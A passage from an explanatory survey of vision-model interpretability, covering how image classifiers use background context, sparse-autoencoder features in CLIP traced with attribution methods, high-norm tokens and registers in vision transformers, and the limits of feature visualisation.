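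Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the top four collections with equal numbers of pictures per class. For DeepWeeds, accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing. For WeedCrop, two of the four networks dropped to almost exactly 50 per cent. Their precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct, averaged over both labels) was 25 per cent. A network gets this score if it gives every patch the same label, because its precision is then 50 per cent for that label and zero for the other. The other two stayed above chance, as did some of the networks trained on Cassava. OpenSprayer was the only collection for which all four networks clearly stayed above chance.

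So the evidence that the background carries information is good in one collection and partial in two more. Even in those collections, the patches may contain some of the object, because a centre patch can show part of a leaf and a weed may extend into the corners. The patches are also enlarged more than elevenfold, which makes them very different from the training pictures. Most importantly, the test shows what a network does when it receives only background, and the network may give the background little weight when a whole plant is visible.

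### Units that respond to background patches

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) looked for units that respond to the background, which can't be identified from accuracy. They used the same four kinds of network and patches from five of the eight collections. They treated each channel as a neuron and averaged its activation over the whole map. In each network they examined a middle layer, a deeper one and one near the end. From each layer they selected 50 channels whose activation varied between patches and was related to the network's confidence.

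They then measured visual properties of each patch, such as the strength and direction of its edges or the coarseness of its texture. To link a channel to one family of properties, they proceeded as follows:

1. They set aside 30 per cent of the patches for the final test.
2. Among the rest, they collected patches that activated the channel to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and patches that activated it to 20 per cent or less, but not zero.
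3. A program searched for a rule that separated the two groups, such as "edge strength between these two values".
4. They divided the patches they had set aside into those that fitted the rule and those that didn't, and compared the channel's activations.

They counted the link as validated if the activations were significantly higher for patches that fitted the rule (p < 0.05 in a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks) and if the difference was large enough. They measured its size with Cliff's delta:

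δ = P(fitting patch activates the channel more) − P(fitting patch activates it less)

We draw one patch from each group at random. The threshold was 0.33, so if there are no ties, the fitting patch has to win about two-thirds of the time.

Of the 48,013 links they tested, 13,164 passed. On average, 40.2 per cent passed in the middle layers, 26.9 per cent in the deeper ones and 12.0 per cent near the end. Some of this decline comes from the choice of tests. They used a language model to choose which properties to test in which layers, and the properties with the highest pass rates, edges and Gabor features (stripes of a given width and direction), were tested only in the middle layers. But the rate for one set of texture measures, tested at all three depths, also fell, from 55.2 to 46.6 to 33.6 per cent, so the decline seems real for at least some properties. It may still be weak evidence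 about context, because late channels could respond to background patterns too complex for these measurements to describe.

In the tests by Dalal and colleagues, the network received each patch as a whole image, so the patch had no surroundings that could affect the channel. They call the validated links context-sensitive because the patches come mostly from the background, which is misleading in our terms. A channel that responds to vertical edges would pass the test on patches of lawn, and presumably on patches of dog as well. The study would need to compare background patches with object patches to show that a channel is specific to backgrounds, and to keep an object the same while changing what surrounds it to show that a channel depends on context.

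The share of validated links also doesn't match the networks' behaviour. Sugarcane had the highest share, 40.5 per cent, though performance on its patches was only moderately above chance, and Cassava had the lowest, 19.2 per cent. Dalal and colleagues note that they didn't test whether any of these channels influence the predictions. The study shows that simple edge and texture measurements describe many middle-layer channels better than late ones.

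### Moving objects to other backgrounds

The clearest way to measure a background's effect is to keep the object and replace everything around it. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) did this with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes that includes versions with the object on a new background. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second network has the same design as the first but was trained only on the nine classes.

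| Network | Original | Background from the same class | From a random class | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes only | 95.8 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 84.5 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| ViT-Base | 96.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 84.9 |

Even replacing the background with one from the same class lowers accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The new background should fit the class as well as the old one did, so this loss probably comes from the editing, which leaves visible edges and unlikely combinations. The second and third columns of figures both come from images edited this way, so the difference between them is the fairest measure of how much misleading backgrounds hurt accuracy. That difference is 5.8 points for ResNet-50 and 14.5 for the version trained on nine classes. The narrower training seems to have made that network more dependent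 on backgrounds.

All four networks were also more accurate with a black background than with one from a random class, even though black areas can themselves cause errors. A wrong background therefore seems to do harm beyond the loss of the right one. Degrading the original background with fog, snow, blur, noise or coarse pixels leaves the type of scene recognisable, and it did much less damage, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.5 points on average.

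Adhikari and colleagues also tried to measure the use of context by calculating, with five attribution methods, the share of each picture's total attribution that fell on the background. In ResNet-50 this share was about 20 per cent higher for wrongly classified ImageNet-9 pictures than for correctly classified ones, which fits the idea that backgrounds mislead the network. But a black background still received more than 30 per cent of the attribution, and replacing the black with noise made little difference. Adhikari and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods are unreliable. The fill may also affect the network, however, because its border traces the object's outline. Either way, if 30 per cent of the attribution for a picture of a dog falls on the lawn, that isn't evidence that the network uses grass to recognise dogs.

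The attribution methods can also miss the background's influence. In one example, ResNet-50 gives a picture of a sofa by the water labels such as "lakeside", but the attribution map highlights the sofa.

### A shortcut or legitimate evidence?

Many researchers describe a network's use of context as a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training pictures and fails elsewhere. PlantVillage may contain one. Dalal and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model trained on only eight background pixels per picture reached 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.6 per cent for guessing. The background can't show symptoms of a plant disease, so the pixels must reflect how the pictures were taken. Yet the networks trained on whole PlantVillage pictures got only 12.9 per cent of the patches right. The enlargement may have hidden the clue, or the networks may not have learned to use it because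 the leaves were informative.

But context can also be good evidence. Suppose we weigh dog against cat, and the ear and the background provide independent evidence:

odds of a dog = odds from the ear × odds from the background

A clear view of an ear might favour a dog over a cat by 50 to 1. If the background is a windowsill, where cats are four times as common as dogs, the odds are still 50/4, or 12.5 to 1, for a dog. A blurred ear that favours a dog by only 2 to 1 leaves odds of 2/4, so "cat" becomes the better answer. If the picture shows a dog, that answer is wrong but reasonable given the evidence. A network relies on a shortcut only if it gives the background more weight than the evidence justifies, so an error on a misleading background isn't enough to show that it does.

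To tell whether a network uses the background only to resolve ambiguity or gives it too much weight, we could blur the object step by step and measure how much the background changes the answer at each step. In the first case, the background would matter only once the object is unclear, while in the second it would matter just as much for a sharp, complete object. The objects in ImageNet-9 stayed intact, so the larger drop after narrow training suggests that that network gave the background too much weight. For the other networks, we can't tell from the average accuracies whether the errors fell on clear objects or on ones that were hard to recognise anyway.

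Using context is clearly legitimate with the anagrams, because the pieces fit both animals by design and only their arrangement can settle which one is shown. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a simpler case of the same kind. The experimenters gave BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, a dart shape (an arrowhead with a notch at the back) whose notch was covered. The nearby edges suggest that the notch continues under the cover, while the overall outline suggests a shape without one. By changing the strength of a single attention head (one of several parallel attention operations in a layer), the experimenters could switch the result from a filled notch to an open one. The visible part of the picture stayed the same, so the change must have come from how the network weighed the local edges against the whole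 shape.

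## What drives a unit that can draw on the whole image?

Because attention mixes information between patches, a token on the lawn behind our dog can carry information about the dog's ear. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature responds to information about ears, and neither the lawn token nor the ear token activates it before the layer. The ear token passes on 10 units of this information and the other tokens pass on none. If the lawn token gives the ear a weight of 0.8, and the ear token gives itself a weight of only 0.3, the result is:

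activation on the lawn = 0.8 × 10 = 8

activation on the ear = 0.3 × 10 = 3

The feature fires most strongly on a patch of grass, but the ear causes it to fire. Naming the feature after its strongest patch would therefore mislabel it "grass".

Units in a convolutional network can also draw on a wide area of the image, within the limits of their receptive fields. *FAME* (2026) shows that some positions in the last 7 × 7 map of ResNet-101 draw on large regions of the photograph rather than mainly on the pixels beneath them. In deep face-recognition networks, positions at the top of the map drew information from the middle of the face.

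### Effective receptive fields for single images

Effective receptive fields are usually averages. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), for example, averages the width of ResNet-50's effective fields over many images. That average can't show which pixels made a unit fire in a particular photograph.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use a definition that applies to one feature k in one image I:

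ERF(k, I) = the set of pairs (p, A(p | zₖ, I)) for every patch p in I

Here zₖ is the feature's activation, and A is the score that an attribution method gives to patch p for that activation. The scores form a map, which can differ between attribution methods.

For convolutional networks, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, build the map layer by layer. They treat all the channels at one position as a single vector v, which is the sum of contributions from positions in the previous layer. The share of a contribution c is:

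share = (c · v) / (v · v)

If v = (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from one position and (0, 4) from another, the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. Multiplying such shares along every path back to the image gives each pixel's score. But these scores measure contributions to the whole vector, not to a single unit. If the dog-ear unit is the first channel, its entire activation of 3 comes from the first position, even though that position's share is only 0.36. For sparse-autoencoder features, both papers instead trace the single number zₖ.

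### Causal Feature Explanation step by step

Han and colleagues call their method Causal Feature Explanation, or CaFE. They applied it to CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer with 24 layers:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the tokens of each layer. They used 500 million patches from ImageNet.
2. Choose a feature and an image, and find the token where the feature is strongest.
3. Pass the activation back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer to the input patches. The rule for this, AttnLRP, divides the relevance at each step among the inputs according to what they contributed, including what arrived through attention.
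4. Rank the input patches by the relevance that reaches them, and interpret the feature from the highest-ranked ones.

In the lawn example, the third step would send most of the relevance from the lawn token back to the ear.

They checked the rankings with an insertion test, which starts with a blank image, adds patches of the photograph in order of rank, and records how quickly the activation returns. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose an image has four patches and the activation, as a share of its original value, goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 as we add them. The area is 0.80. If a worse ranking gives 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the area is 0.20.

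Han and colleagues compared CaFE with a ranking by activation, which inserts the patches where the feature fires most. CaFE restored the activation faster across the layers, and it helped a little even for features that fire on their own evidence. AttnLRP did better than the three other attribution methods. The paper reports these results mainly as curves, without a table of scores or a measure of how much the advantage varies between features.

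The baseline in this comparison is also easy to beat. If a feature fires on an empty floor because of an object elsewhere, the baseline first inserts pieces of floor, so almost any map that highlights the main object would do better. Comparing CaFE with a map made for the class label, or for a different feature in the same image, would show whether CaFE finds the evidence for this particular feature.

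The blank canvas is also a problem because a mostly empty picture can itself alter activations (the missingness bias described earlier). An activation may return slowly because the network doesn't process any of the picture normally until more of it is present. Han and colleagues also don't specify whether they measure the activation at the original token or wherever it is highest in the new image. This choice could change the curve considerably for a feature that can fire in an incidental place.

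### "Despair", "roaring face" and "Three"

In one picture, the feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" is strongest at a token on the background floor. Using CaFE, they trace the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Similarly, a "roaring face" feature needs eyes and a nose, and an open mouth alone does not activate it.

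The feature "Three", number 14 in layer 22, fires at seemingly arbitrary places. Kim and colleagues describe three images that strongly activate it. The relevance falls on three round objects in the first, two dogs and a person in the second, and the digit 3 on a ball in the third. The digit makes it less likely that the feature responds just to small groups of things, and CLIP learned from captions, where the word "three" could fit all of these pictures. But three images are little evidence for a concept of number. Pictures of two and four similar objects, and of balls with other digits, would be a better test.

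Maps for a "knight armour" feature concentrate on the metal, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature detects the armour itself and not its surroundings. A map alone can't establish this. We would also need to measure how the feature responds to the same armour on a shop dummy or in a museum case, as in the two-by-two test of the ear and the dog.

The class token does not correspond to any patch, so its features have no location to inspect. Kim and colleagues traced relevance back to the pixels and found that a feature they call "Green Image" draws on green areas throughout the scene.

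### How common are these features?

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They called a feature non-local if its strongest patches didn't match the area CaFE identified. Such features were rare before layer 9, and the few in those early layers fired only on the class token. The share of non-local features was highest in layer 22, at about 14 per cent.

If 14 per cent of a random sample of 100 features qualify, the share in the whole dictionary could still be anywhere from roughly 8 to 22 per cent. These 100 probably aren't a random sample, because Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose training usually forces the first features to reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones. The first 100 therefore tend to be the broadest, and the rest of the dictionary could have a higher or lower share. "Three" is among the first 100,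 while "Despair" is number 6,824.

The count also depends on the researchers' judgement, which they acknowledge is subjective, and on the accuracy of the attribution. If AttnLRP gives a wrong map for a feature that fires exactly where its evidence is, the feature counts as non-local. The rise towards the late layers is still plausible, because each attention layer can add information from other tokens to each token.

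*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind of displaced feature in DINOv2. It uses a dictionary of 32,000 features trained on a version of the network with 261 tokens per image. Some features that matter for classification fire everywhere except on the object, and the paper calls these "Elsewhere" features. In a picture of a rabbit, such a feature would be active on the grass and inactive on the rabbit. To tell it from an ordinary grass feature, we could remove the rabbit and see whether the activation on the grass disappears.

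### Does attribution show what causes an activation?

Suppose one unit adds 2 for spilled pills and 2 for a frowning face. A second unit starts at −4, adds 4 for each, and sets negative totals to zero. The second unit fires only when both are present, like the unit in the two-by-two test that fired only for a combination.

| Picture | Unit that adds | Unit that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Pills and face | 4 | 4 |
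| Pills only | 2 | 0 |
| Face only | 2 | 0 |
| Share of attribution for pills and face | half each | half each |

Pills and face play the same role within each unit, so an attribution method that treats equal inputs equally has to give each half the credit. The two units' maps then look identical, though only the second unit depends on the combination. Testing a claim such as "fires only when pills appear with a frowning face" therefore requires pictures with one of the two removed. The insertion test could provide this evidence for a single feature, because adding only the pills would leave the second unit at zero, but an average curve over many features hides the difference.

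Inserting patches is an intervention, so it provides some causal evidence. It shows that the chosen patches can restore the activation on a blank background, but not that the activation in the original photograph depended on them. To test that, we would replace the pills with harmless objects such as coins, leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, and record the activation on the floor.

Kim and colleagues make more careful claims than those in the first paper. They keep the initials but change the name to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, describe the insertion test as a proxy, and do not claim formal causal identification. They report that CaFE "generally" did better than the ranking by activation, and that Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, came close behind AttnLRP.

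Another experiment in their paper shows why a fast recovery can mislead. In ResNet-50, they inserted internal concepts from one layer and measured how closely the next layer's activations matched a target concept. When they used Integrated Gradients to rank the concepts, the match sometimes rose above its original level and fell back only after they inserted the concepts that counted against the target. The favourable concepts alone can thus produce a stronger response than the complete input. The same could happen with patches if part of a photograph normally suppresses a feature.

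Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from a different input and measures the effect. This requires a separate run for every replacement. A faster version, attribution patching, approximates the effects using gradients.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) instead strengthen or weaken a feature inside a network and use a second network to turn the altered tokens back into an image. For example, strengthening one feature made a car's headlights taller and brighter. The images show what the feature represents to the second network, which may differ from what makes the feature fire in a photograph.

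Gu and colleagues found that patch features responded in the intended direction in 64.4 per cent of cases and class-token features in 87.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. To change a class-token feature without disturbing others too much, they had to combine at least 32 patch features. In one example, the patch feature with the most influence was an "Elsewhere" feature. A class-token feature may therefore have no single region or part that explains it.

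### Tokens that store information about the whole image

Some patch tokens seem to lose much of the information about their own patch. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues found that large transformers have some high-norm tokens, whose vectors have a much larger norm, or length, than those of other tokens. These tokens usually appear in plain areas, such as an empty background. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network uses them to store information about the whole image.

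Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these experiments. They treated the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms as high-norm tokens, then trained simple classifiers to name an ImageNet picture from just one of its tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Class token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
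|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 81.56 | 50.04 | 68.33 |
| DeiT3-M | 81.08 | 69.18 | 78.96 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.77 | 59.22 | 69.48 |
| DINOv2-S | 74.81 | 55.61 | 57.00 |
| Swin-S | 82.01 | 74.12 | 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 80.89 | 69.29 | 63.54 |

In the first three networks, high-norm tokens carry much more information about the class than ordinary ones. In DINOv2-G they also carry less information about their own patch. A classifier could identify the exact position of 45.48 per cent of ordinary tokens but only 7.60 per cent of high-norm ones. DINOv2-S has no clear high-norm tokens, and the difference is small, as expected. The result is reversed in PVT, which, like Swin, processes the image at several resolutions, so it doesn't hold for every kind of transformer.

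Ordinary tokens, like high-norm ones, carry information about the whole image. One ordinary token, chosen at random, is enough to identify the image's class out of 1,000 at least half of the time. Some of these tokens lie on the object itself, so this result doesn't measure how much information they contain from elsewhere in the image.

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few empty tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and give the network somewhere else to store this information. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of DINOv2-G. The model's accuracy also rose slightly, from 86.90 to 87.29 per cent.

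The position of a high-norm token seems largely incidental. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that editing the activations of certain "register neurons" can make high-norm tokens appear at any chosen position. If a feature fires on such a token, the patch at that position may have little to do with it. This could explain some of the non-local features in CLIP, but Han and colleagues didn't check whether their non-local features fire on high-norm tokens.

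Registers also affect what the class token contains. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) restricted the class token to drawing on only patch tokens or only registers. Patch tokens were enough to reproduce the class token in small networks, but in larger ones a classifier did poorly on the patch-only version. To explain a class-token feature in a large network, we may therefore have to trace it through the registers to the source of their information.

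#### Do high-norm tokens store texture instead?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the registers and the high-norm tokens of layer 8 in DINOv2-small, and used a language model to describe the patches that activated each feature most. The descriptions of register features mostly named objects and other high-level concepts, while those of high-norm features named textures and backgrounds.

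However, high-norm tokens mostly lie on plain backgrounds, so their strongest patches will show plain backgrounds whatever the tokens contain. The descriptions thus repeat the error that CaFE is meant to avoid. It is also unclear whether the tokens were unusual. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37 per cent with the highest norms, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found no clear high-norm tokens in the final layer of the same small network.

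Varma and colleagues also set features to zero and measured how much the network's representation of the image changed. Removing the five most active register features lowered the representation's similarity to the original by 48.17 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent for high-norm features. But removing the five least active register features lowered it by almost as much, 47.05 per cent. The network is therefore sensitive to disturbed registers, but the result is little evidence of what individual features mean. Replacing one register with its average had almost no effect, while replacing two caused an abrupt change.

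### A test that doesn't rely on attribution

Ro and colleagues look for context-dependent features without tracing relevance. They enlarge a photograph to be one patch wider and taller than the network's input, then take one crop from the top left and another from the bottom right. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but different position codes, and the patches along the edges differ.

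If a feature depends only on the pixels of a patch, it should fire on the same patches in both crops. Ro and colleagues measure how far its activity moves as the smallest average distance that the activity in one map would have to shift to match the other. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared area and average the result over the feature's five strongest images. On a shared area of 13 × 13 patches, the diagonal is about 18.4 patches, so activity that moves by 5 patches gets a score of 5/18.4 ≈ 0.27.

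High-norm tokens were very unstable. Between crops that differed by only one patch in each direction, the class token's attention to them in CLIP ViT-B/16 moved by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to ordinary tokens. A large group of features had low scores, and smaller groups had high scores. When Ro and colleagues removed features, they found that low-scoring ones mainly carried spatial detail, while high-scoring ones mainly carried information about the whole scene.

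This supports the claim that some CLIP features fire in places that have little to do with their meaning. The evidence comes from a different group and needs no human judgement. But the score doesn't show what drives a feature, and it can miss some context dependence. A feature that always fires on the floor next to spilled pills would get a low score, because its activation moves with the picture. The method also rescales each activation map to the same total, so a feature whose activation drops from 8 to 2 on the same patch would get a score of zero.

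No other group seems to have repeated the insertion test or the hand count from the CaFE study, and researchers still interpret features from the patches where they are strongest. *D-Scope* (2026), a method for transformers that generate images, cuts out the patch around the token where a feature is strongest. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also shows single patches, because features in early layers often fire on only a few patches of an image. This is reasonable for early layers, where Han and colleagues found few non-local features. In late layers, however, the strongest patch may not show what drives the feature.

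## What do feature visualisations reveal about the context a unit needs?

The photographs that most strongly activate our dog-ear unit show ears along with whatever else the photographers included. Feature visualisation instead builds an image from random noise. A snout or lawn next to the ear in that image may be there because the unit needs it, but it could appear for other reasons. A unit can also need surroundings that never appear in its visualisation.

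### One step of the optimisation

The program looks for the image x* that gives the highest value of an activation minus a penalty:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses this form. Nobody can try every possible image, so the program moves uphill in small steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write out the step for the activation alone. With the penalty it becomes:

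x ← x + η · (gradient of a − λ · gradient of R)

For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the value rises as that pixel gets brighter, and η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed.

We can follow this with the edge filter from the section on masks, which has the weights 1, 0 and −1. Let R be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, with λ = 2 and η = 0.1, and start from even grey:

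| Step | The three pixels | Activation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.66, 0.50, 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| End | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

In the first step the penalty has no gradient, because all the pixels are equal. The activation has the gradient (1, 0, −1), so the first pixel gets brighter by 0.1 and the last darker by 0.1. In the second step the penalty opposes the first pixel's change with a gradient of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. This leaves a net gradient of 0.6, so the pixel brightens by only 0.06. The steps shrink until the two gradients cancel. Without the penalty, the first pixel would become pure white and the last pure black.

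The middle pixel never changes, because it doesn't affect the filter's activation and the penalties on its two sides cancel. Similarly, a lawn appears in a feature visualisation only if it raises the activation or lowers the penalty, and the finished picture doesn't show which.

### Settings that add or remove surroundings

The program can maximise the unit at one position or over a whole channel. At one position, only the pixels in the receptive field have a gradient. A unit at the end of VGG-16's fourth group of convolutions has a receptive field 92 pixels wide, so on a 224-pixel canvas everything outside that square stays noise unless the penalty smooths it. Inside the square, the gradient, which Luo and colleagues used to measure the effective receptive field, is usually weak near the edge. Context far from the centre therefore develops slowly and may be missing only because the program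 stopped too soon. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps and reports that the optimisation still seemed to improve with exponentially more.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the channel objective as the sum of the activation over all rows and columns. Each additional ear raises this sum. If an ear adds 10 and a patch of grass adds 1 to the response of the ear beside it, filling a space with another ear raises the sum more than filling it with grass. An image full of ears can therefore come from a unit that responds more strongly to ears on grass.

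The size of the canvas also limits how much of the surroundings a visualisation can show. On a canvas 64 pixels wide, the 92-pixel receptive field extends past the border, where there is only padding.

Most programs also shift, scale or rotate the picture slightly before each step, so that it can't depend on noise that works only in one exact alignment. *Feature Visualization* shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes preserve the arrangement of an ear and its surroundings because they move both together. But with a one-position objective, surroundings near the edge of the receptive field will fall outside it on some steps, so the program optimises them less strongly. Random crops have a stronger effect. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports that small crops add definition, but that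 using only small crops produces tiny, unwanted objects.

The penalty, or any other rule that keeps the picture natural, is called a prior. *Feature Visualization* arranges priors from weak to strong. Weak ones penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the picture at each step. Both suppress noise, but also real edges and fine textures. Grass is a fine texture, so a weak prior could keep it out of the picture even if the unit responds to it.

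Strong priors use an image generator trained on photographs, which makes the pictures realistic but brings back the photographs' correlations. As with inpainting, the generator will tend to add a dog around an ear, whether or not the unit responds to dogs. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, likewise object that a generator makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study. Newer methods adjust the text prompt of a diffusion model instead of the pixels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that this loses information, because a prompt can't express everything in an image, and that the loss is worse for units inside the network than for class outputs.

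### Dumbbells with arms attached

The best-known visualisation to include an object's surroundings comes from Google's *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the classes of an image classifier. The images for "dumbbell" contained both dumbbells and the muscular arms of a weightlifter. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

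Their prior only required the picture to have statistics like those of natural images, such as neighbouring pixels that resemble each other. It contained no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. This is good evidence that arms raised the "dumbbell" score, but not that a high score requires them. Arms could be additional class evidence, like the fingers that counted towards "tench" in a BagNet, and a dumbbell on a bare floor might still get the right label. The pictures also concern only a class output, so the same network could contain a hidden unit that responds to the metal weights alone.

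Suppose the optimised picture for our ear unit shows an ear on a lawn. There are three possible explanations, which we can separate by removing the lawn (the activations are invented):

| Why the lawn is in the picture | Activation with the lawn | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit needs it | 8 | 0 |
| It helps a little | 8 | 7 |
| It comes from the prior | 8 | 8 |

The program adds the lawn in both cases, because it makes any change that raises the total. To tell the cases apart, we need to remove the lawn and measure the unit's response, bearing in mind that whatever replaces the lawn may also affect it.

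Görgün and colleagues show how the third case can arise for an ear unit in ResNet-50. Their method collects reference photographs or patches that suit the unit and makes the new image produce similar activations in earlier layers, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations of both images and pulls the new image's largest value towards the reference's largest, the second towards the second, and so on. If a channel has the values 9, 1 and 5 in the new image and 2, 8 and 4 in the reference, the targets are 8, 2 and 4.

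Matching a visualisation's activations to those of reference patches copies whatever the patches have in common. In an example from Görgün and colleagues, one earlier channel was active on the ears and another on the background. Matching both would add background to the picture, although only the ear contributed to the ear unit's response. The researchers therefore multiply each activation by its relevance, the share of the unit's response that an attribution method assigns to it, before matching. This removes much of the irrelevant background. The result depends on the attribution, which can't show whether a unit needs a background such as a lawn or whether the lawn merely strengthens its response.

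#### When the surroundings are missing

A picture that shows only ears doesn't prove that the unit can do without a dog, because the program can make up for a missing dog by exaggerating the ears. For example, one unit in the two-by-two test starts at −4 and adds 4 for an ear and 4 for a dog. A single ear brings it only to 0, so it needs the dog as well. But if each further ear adds another 4, three ears and no dog give −4 + 12 = 8. If a dog's body takes up as much of the canvas as two ears, the program will paint ears instead, and the picture won't show that the unit depends on dogs.

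Optimised images can drive much stronger responses than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised a still image through V-JEPA 2, a video network, and a second model that predicts brain activity from that network's output. The image raised the predicted response of a brain area for faces about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face. The comparison used only one photograph and one line drawing, but it illustrates why the way a unit responds at such extremes may tell us little about how it responds to an ordinary ear.

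### Several settings for one unit

A single optimised picture shows at most a few of the settings in which a unit responds. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a way to produce several, which they call facets. They applied it to a close relative of AlexNet:

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training pictures of a class, and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
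2. Compress these activations to 50 numbers and then to two, so that similar pictures lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 pictures nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Run the optimisation from each average instead of from noise.

For hidden units, they used the 1,000 validation pictures or patches that activated the unit most.

The pictures for "bow tie" showed a tie on a white background, on one person, on two people and on cats. Those for "fishing reel" included close-ups of reels, reels next to fish, and people fishing at sea. If a unit responds strongly to all of these, it doesn't need any one of the settings, though a detail such as a person holding a rod may help it respond to a particular picture.

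However, the starting picture supplies some of the surroundings. An average of pictures taken at sea is mostly blue, and the optimisation may leave the blue in place even if it doesn't increase the unit's activation. Nguyen and colleagues also started from single photographs and from blends of two. The program usually redrew the subject in the style of the starting picture but changed details, such as the number of ostriches on a grassy plain. In other cases it departed from the starting picture, producing a whole pepper from a stuffed or cut-open one. The stuffing may have no effect on the unit's activation, or whole peppers may be so common in the training images that the optimisation tends to produce them.

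In one visualisation of "fishing reel" that started from a picture of a fish on grass, the program added more fish, not reels. The starting picture held only one fish, so the extra ones can't just be left over from it. Fish probably raised the "fishing reel" score, at least in that picture, much as arms did for dumbbells.

Nguyen and colleagues also used a prior that directly affects surroundings. Optimised pictures tend to contain many fragments of the same object, such as several ostrich heads. To get one central object, they first produced a blurry picture and then updated the pixels in the centre more often than those at the edge. This makes the pictures easier to recognise, but makes detailed surroundings less likely to develop.

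A unit may also respond mainly to the setting. The visualisation of one unit in the first fully connected layer looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 pictures that activated the unit most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest the name "something underwater". The unit could be responding to the water, to the animals and divers separately, or to a combination. Nguyen and colleagues tried two attribution methods, which didn't settle the question. Testing the unit on pictures of empty water and of a turtle on a beach would be more direct.

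### Visualisations for transformers

In a vision transformer, the receptive field covers the whole image, so it doesn't limit the visualisation. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one entry of the token vector as a channel and summed it over all tokens. They applied the same 1,000-step procedure to ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks.

In ViT-B/16, the pictures for the first two layers showed fine dots, lines and stripes. By the fifth layer they showed complex patterns that extended over the whole canvas. The pictures for whole classes had recognisable content, such as the red and black spots of a ladybird, but were more diffuse than those of the convolutional networks and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention. That is plausible, but they judged the pictures by eye, and a procedure developed for convolutional networks may work less well on a transformer.

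Summing over tokens also removes the information we need about context. In the previous section, a feature fired on a lawn token because of an ear elsewhere in the image. An optimised picture for that feature might show the ear and no lawn, which would correct the misleading label "grass". But if the picture shows both, we can't tell from the sum which part drove which token. To find out, we would have to optimise for one token at a time and then change parts of the picture.

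Görgün and colleagues obtained clearer class pictures from two large transformers, ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, for which older methods mostly produced repetitive patterns. These clearer pictures are not necessarily better evidence about context, because the method matches how often each activation value occurs, not where it occurs, and so does little to directly constrain how the parts are arranged. They acknowledge that all the methods they compared, including their own, have trouble with complex spatial arrangements. A picture with an ear, a snout and grass in the wrong places therefore doesn't show that the network ignores layout.

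### Starting from a photograph

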